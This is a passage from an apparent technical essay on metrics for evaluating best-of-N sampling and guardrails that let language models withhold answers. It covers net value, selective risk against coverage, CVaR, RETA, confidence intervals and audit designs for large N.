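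Scoring a withheld response as zero is also a choice. If it is worth a instead, subtracting a from every outcome and rescaling gives an equivalent score in which the penalty for a false positive is (c + a)/(1 − a). If a human agent handles the withheld questions, and this is worth half as much as an immediate good answer (a = 0.5), a c of 1 becomes equivalent to a c of 3. If withholding only annoys the user (a = −0.2), a c of 1 becomes equivalent to a c of 0.67.

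Net value also has a natural baseline, because a system that never answers scores zero. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compared ways of stopping Qwen3-14B, an open language model, from giving wrong answers to factual questions. These included a filter based on the model's own confidence and a selector trained to judge answers. On 2,000 questions from the TriviaQA collection, the selector answered 31% with an error rate of 14.5%, while the filter answered 20% with an error rate of 23.0%. On 500 questions from the NQ-Open collection, the selector again had the best score of any method that answered questions, but that score was negative, so declining every question would have been better.

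Systems that behave very differently can have the same net value. With c = 3, a system that passes 50 acceptable responses and no bad ones scores the same as one that passes 80 acceptable responses and 10 bad ones. The formula also gives every false positive the same weight, however harmful it is. A developer who chooses c after seeing the results can often make a preferred setting score highest, so it is safer to fix c beforehand or publish the value of c at which the settings break even.

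### The error rate at each answer rate

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose c can plot the share of passed responses that are unacceptable against the answer rate. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, call these quantities "selective risk" and "coverage". Each pass mark gives one point, and moving the mark traces a curve. The film-review results at N = 32 give three points, although the guardrail's selection procedure was slightly different:

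| Pass mark | Answer rate | Error rate among answers | Bad answers per 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 19.4% | 19.4 |
| Zero | 87% | 12.0% | 10.5 |
| Guardrail | 56% | 5.6% | 3.2 |

Where to stop on the curve depends on c. C. K. Chow formalised the trade-off between errors and rejections. Chow's rule is to withhold a response if its chance of being acceptable is below c/(1 + c), which is 50% for c = 1 and 83% for c = 5. Only 29% of the responses that fell below the zero mark were acceptable, so withholding them makes sense for either value of c. The guardrail reduced the number of passed responses by another 633, of which 77% were acceptable, so this further reduction makes sense for c = 5 but not for c = 1.

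Chow's rule requires a probability, and a scorer's rating usually isn't one. Calibration turns ratings into probabilities by adjusting them to match observed frequencies, but it doesn't give the scorer the ability to separate good responses from bad. Luo and colleagues stress that a scorer can be well calibrated without having this ability, or the reverse. If a system is right 70% of the time, a scorer that rates every answer at 70% is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which to withhold. A scorer that rates every right answer at 90% and every wrong one at 80% is badly calibrated, but a pass mark of 85% would separate them perfectly.

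The curve also helps show whether a rising false positive count is a real problem. In the theoretical example of a good scorer with its pass mark at the median, false positives rose from 12.5 per 100 prompts at N = 1 to 17.2 at N = 3, partly because the answer rate rose from 50% to 87.5%. At the same answer rate, N = 3 is better than N = 1. If the pass mark at N = 3 is high enough to bring the answer rate back to 50%, there are only 4.8 false positives per 100 prompts, and the error rate among answers is 9.5%, compared with 25% at N = 1.

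The example with 80 easy and 20 hard prompts gives the opposite result. The error rate among accepted answers is 6% at N = 1 and 19% at N = 32. The scorer only accepts or rejects answers, so there is no threshold to raise, and withholding accepted answers at random wouldn't change the error rate.

The usual one-number summary is the area under the curve, which averages the error rate over all answer rates. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this gives too much weight to failures with the highest scores. With 100 responses, a failure ranked first adds 7.3 times as much to the area as a failure ranked 50th. They propose dividing the false positives by all prompts, including those where the system withholds its answer, as in the last column of the table. In the area under the resulting curve, the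 failure ranked first counts only about twice as much as the one ranked 50th, because it clears about twice as many pass marks. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six data sets, the change altered the rankings on five of the data sets. Both areas still average over pass marks that no developer would use.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, instead set a reliability target and measure how much human review a system needs to reach it. They tested 16 AI agents on audits of patient records, using 750 cases. Two agents had almost the same accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of cases for the first agent and 29.6% for the second. The researchers use one set of cases to choose the rule for sending cases to a person and another set to test it, so that a chance fit to the first set doesn't inflate the results.

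Error rates mean little when the answer rate is very low. At τ = 0.85, the Qwen filter passed 2 of the 2,000 TriviaQA answers, and both were correct, so its error rate was 0%. The selector answered 21% of the questions with an error rate of 11%, and its net value was about 50 times as high. On NQ-Open, the filter passed one answer, which was wrong, so its error rate was 100%. Its net value was still better than that of the selector, which made several mistakes.

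### The worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average of the worst fraction of outcomes. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that scores 0 on 4% of runs, 0.5 on 8% and 1 on the rest. The worst 10% of runs are the 4% that score 0 and another 6% that score 0.5, so the CVaR is (0.04 × 0 + 0.06 × 0.5)/0.10 = 0.3.

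CVaR can distinguish systems with the same mean. Systems A and B in the first section both averaged 0.40, but the worst 10% of responses averaged 0.4 for System A and −0.8 for System B. CVaR also reflects how bad the failures are, but it may not change when their number does. If System B halved its bad responses from 20 per 100 to 10, the worst 10% would still average −0.8.

When answers are simply right or wrong, CVaR adds nothing to the mean. Bourigault and colleagues prove that if results below the maximum are rarer than the chosen fraction α, then

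CVaR = (mean − (1 − α) × maximum)/α.

With α = 10%, an accuracy of 95% gives a CVaR of 0.5, and 97% gives 0.7. If at least 10% of answers are wrong, the CVaR is zero, whether the error rate is 10% or 90%.

For right-or-wrong tasks, a more informative measure is the average chance of success on the tenth of problems where that chance is lowest. In Fitas's study of GSM8K, the 8-billion-parameter model's mean accuracy rose as N grew, but this average fell to zero because the system ended up getting 15 of the 127 problems wrong every time.

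CVaR requires a quality scale on which differences reflect harm, which scores based on human preferences may not provide. It also uses no pass mark, so it does not distinguish failures the scorer flagged from those it approved. Estimating it takes many responses, because at α = 10% nine tenths of them only show where the worst tenth begins. For multi-step workflows, Bourigault and colleagues reduce the number of model calls needed by restarting runs at the steps that most affect the worst results. In six-step reviews of financial questions, this gave a mean squared error 2.4 to 3.4 times smaller than complete runs with the same number of model calls. The method does not apply to best-of-N, which has no intermediate steps to restart from.

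### The quality of the top-rated fraction

CVaR looks at the responses that are worst according to the ground truth. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, look at the responses that the scorer rates highest. For each prompt, their measure, RETA (short for "reliability at η"), is

RETA(η) = average true quality of the top fraction η by score ÷ average true quality of all responses,

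which they then average over prompts. A value of 1 means that the scorer does no better than picking at random.

RETA was introduced because curves of true quality against N were noisy. Each point on such a curve depends on a single response per set of candidates, and choosing the second-best response instead of the best gave noticeably different results. RETA averages over many responses with similar ranks. Setting η to about 2/(N + 1) makes the average rank the same as in best-of-N, so RETA covers roughly the same ranks. For N = 32, that is the top 6%.

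The RETA benchmark has 100 prompts with 256 responses each. GPT-4 scored every response ten times to provide the ground truth, for about $199 in total. Testing another reward model on the same responses needs no new labels. Estimating RETA involves repeatedly drawing smaller sets from the 256 responses, finding the top fraction of each set and averaging the results. For 256 responses, the sets contain about 121 to 202 responses, a compromise between an accurate cut-off and low random variation.

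Dividing by the prompt's average makes prompts easier to compare, but it also gives the same gain more weight when the average is low. A one-point gain raises the ratio by 0.5 if the average quality is 2 but by only 0.125 if it is 8. The ratio also depends on where the quality scale starts, and it becomes meaningless if the average is zero or negative, as it could be in the film-review experiment. A high ratio can also occur when the top responses are poor. If a prompt's average is 2 out of 10, a RETA of 1.5 means the top responses average only 3. Since RETA is itself an average, excellent responses in the top fraction can offset terrible ones.

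RETA would count failures if acceptable responses scored 1 and unacceptable ones 0. Its numerator would then be the precision of a threshold that admits the top fraction η of responses.

Gui and colleagues subtract the average instead of dividing by it. In terms of the curve Q(u), the average true reward at score rank u, their tail statistic is

(1/η)∫ Q(u) du − μ,

where the integral runs from 1 − η to 1 and μ is the average reward of all responses. It depends only on ranks, so rescaling the scores can't change it, and it works with zero or negative rewards. A negative value means that the scorer's favourite responses are worse than average.

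When Tulu-3 8B scored MATH-500 answers together with their questions, the 1% it scored highest were 5.4 points more accurate than average. When it received only the answers, in the wrong format, the top 1% were 3.1 points less accurate than average, which matches the fall in accuracy at large N.

Gui and colleagues used the statistic to predict where a cap on N would improve accuracy on held-out prompts. It ranked a case that benefited above one that didn't 98.3% of the time. The scorer's accuracy on ordinary pairs was about as good a predictor, at 97.2%, and only 9 of the 130 cases benefited, so the data can't show which predictor is better. A third predictor, the spread of the highest scores, needs no ground-truth labels, but it ranked the cases correctly only 35.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

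A positive tail statistic isn't evidence of safety. In the theoretical example with Laplace errors, selection raised the acceptable share on a hard prompt from 2% to 5%, so the tail statistic would be +3 points even though the other 95% were false positives. The fraction used for the tail also has to suit N, the number of responses sampled. Gui and colleagues used the top eighth of 32 responses, which is too wide to reveal a fault confined to the top 1%.

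### How certain a difference is

All these measures come from samples. The film-review experiment's 104 and 210 false positives, out of an assumed 2,000 responses each, are rates of 5.2% and 10.5%. If all the responses are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.052 × 0.948/2,000 + 0.105 × 0.895/2,000) = 0.0085.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 ± 1.7 percentage points, or 3.6 to 7.0.

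Assuming independence may make the margin too small or too large. If the 2,000 responses came from two runs on each of 1,000 prompts, and both runs always had the same outcome, there would be only 1,000 independent observations and the margin would be 2.3 points. But testing both values of N on the same prompts can make the comparison more precise. If every prompt with a false positive at N = 1 also had one at N = 32, the margin would be only 1.0 point. Calculating the actual margin requires the outcome for each prompt at both values of N, which the totals don't provide.

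Estimates for rare events can be very uncertain. For example, the Qwen filter's two correct answers out of two are consistent with a true error rate as high as 78% (one-sided 95% limit).

### Why small values of N can't settle large ones

The theory of score ranks showed that results at small N do not guarantee results at large N. Fitas calculated how far off an extrapolation could be. For the 8-billion-parameter model's programs, Fitas took the exact average accuracies from N = 1 to N = 8 and searched for the curves Q that matched all eight but gave the lowest and highest accuracy at N = 100. The lowest was 18.6% and the highest was 99.2%, while the true accuracy was 71.5%.

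This happens because the averages for N = 1 to 8 use weights that change smoothly across the ranks, so a curve can rise and dip near the top in a way that cancels out in all eight. At N = 100, nearly all the weight is on the top few percent, where the same rises and dips no longer cancel. The extreme curves are contrived, and Fitas doesn't suggest that they are typical, but the eight averages don't rule them out.

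Adding exact averages up to N = 20 narrows the range to 69.0–73.7%, but nobody has exact averages in practice. When Fitas allowed for the uncertainty from having only 164 programming tasks, the range widened to 10.2–99.9%. The same problem affects false positive rates, which are integrals with the same weights.

The remedy is to record the rank and true quality of individual responses. Fitas proves that an audit of this kind can estimate accuracy at every N up to a chosen limit with a mean squared error of the order of

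(1 + log N)/T + N/M,

where T is the number of responses with ground-truth labels, M is the number of responses generated and scored, and N is the limit.

The number of labels grows with log N because each range of N depends on a different band of ranks. Accuracy at N = 16 depends mostly on roughly the top 1/16 of responses, and accuracy at N = 256 mostly on the top 1/256. Each band needs its own labels, but a sixteenfold increase in N adds only one band. The number of responses grows in proportion to N because a response in the top 1/N appears about once in every N draws. Raising the largest N from 100 to 10,000 takes 1.8 times as many labels and 100 times as many responses. This tradeoff suits human checking, where labels cost far more than responses.

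The evaluator gets these savings by labeling more of the high-ranking responses and giving each of those labels less weight to compensate. Fitas simulated the audit 2,000 times with 500 labels on 82 held-out programming tasks and recorded the largest error at any N from 1 to 100. In 95% of the simulations, that error was at most 6.0 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 14.3 points when the labels were spread evenly. The theory assumes that the evaluator knows each response's true rank, which requires a large pool of scored responses.

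### Certifying a whole curve

When a developer chooses N from a measured curve, the N that looks best may look best only by luck. A 95% confidence interval calculated separately at each N doesn't account for this, because its 95% coverage applies to an N chosen in advance. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (September 2026) worked out what is needed to get a band that covers the true accuracy at every N at once, so that the developer can choose any N after seeing the results.

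The paper's main example has 100 questions from MMLU-Pro and values of N up to 64. Generating 64 answers to each question, 6,400 in all, gives an unbiased estimate of the whole curve. Guaranteeing that estimate to within 3.1 points with 95% confidence takes 192,000 answers with a standard fixed-sample-size design, while the paper's method needed 79,133.

The saving comes from treating the benchmark as a fixed list of questions. At N = 64, about three quarters of the variance in whether a selected answer is correct comes from differences between questions, since the system nearly always gets some questions right and nearly always gets others wrong. Picking questions at random therefore adds uncertainty, because the result depends on which ones come up. Sarkar and Baichoo remove that uncertainty by using every question equally often.

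The method runs the system on each question in pairs of independent runs and counts how often the two selected answers differ in correctness. If a question's chance of success is p, the two answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance within the question. Once the band is narrow enough at the largest values of N, the method stops generating sequences that long. It also needs relatively few labels, because only an answer that outscores all the earlier ones can change the selection. The kth answer does so with probability 1/k, so a run of 64 answers needs about 4.7 labels on average.

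The method works for any yes-or-no outcome that each run determines at every N, so it could also certify a false positive curve if the pass mark is fixed in advance. However, a band of ±3.1 points would be too wide for the film reviews, because the ranges at N = 1 (2.1% to 8.3%) and N = 32 (7.4% to 13.6%) would overlap. The guarantee also covers only the questions on the list. For new questions, the evaluator also has to account for the differences between questions.

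### What an evaluation should publish

Publishing the four outcome counts at every N would avoid many of these problems. Readers can use them to calculate precision, recall, the answer rate and the net value for any penalty on errors. Rho and Lee's readers could have checked whether precision rose or fell if they had been given all four counts at N = 1 as well as N = 32.

The evaluation should also state the pass mark, whether it changed with N, and whether the system withheld responses below it. If quality is graded, the evaluation should report the mean along with the value given to withheld responses.

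Finally, the counts need to be split by prompt difficulty. The evaluator should measure difficulty with the ground truth, because the scorer's own ratings can hide exactly the prompts on which it makes mistakes. A separate sample of responses is best for this, since otherwise a run of bad luck can make an ordinary prompt look hard. For the theoretical example with 80 easy and 20 hard prompts, the published table would look like this:

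| Prompts | N | Acceptable, passes | Unacceptable, passes | Acceptable, below the mark | Unacceptable, below the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 57.6 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 14.4 |
| Easy | 32 | 77.8 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 17.6 |
| Hard | 32 | 3.0 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The hard prompts account for 14.6 of the 15.2 additional false positives, while the easy prompts account for 20.2 of the 22.9 additional acceptable responses. The combined totals would not show this split.
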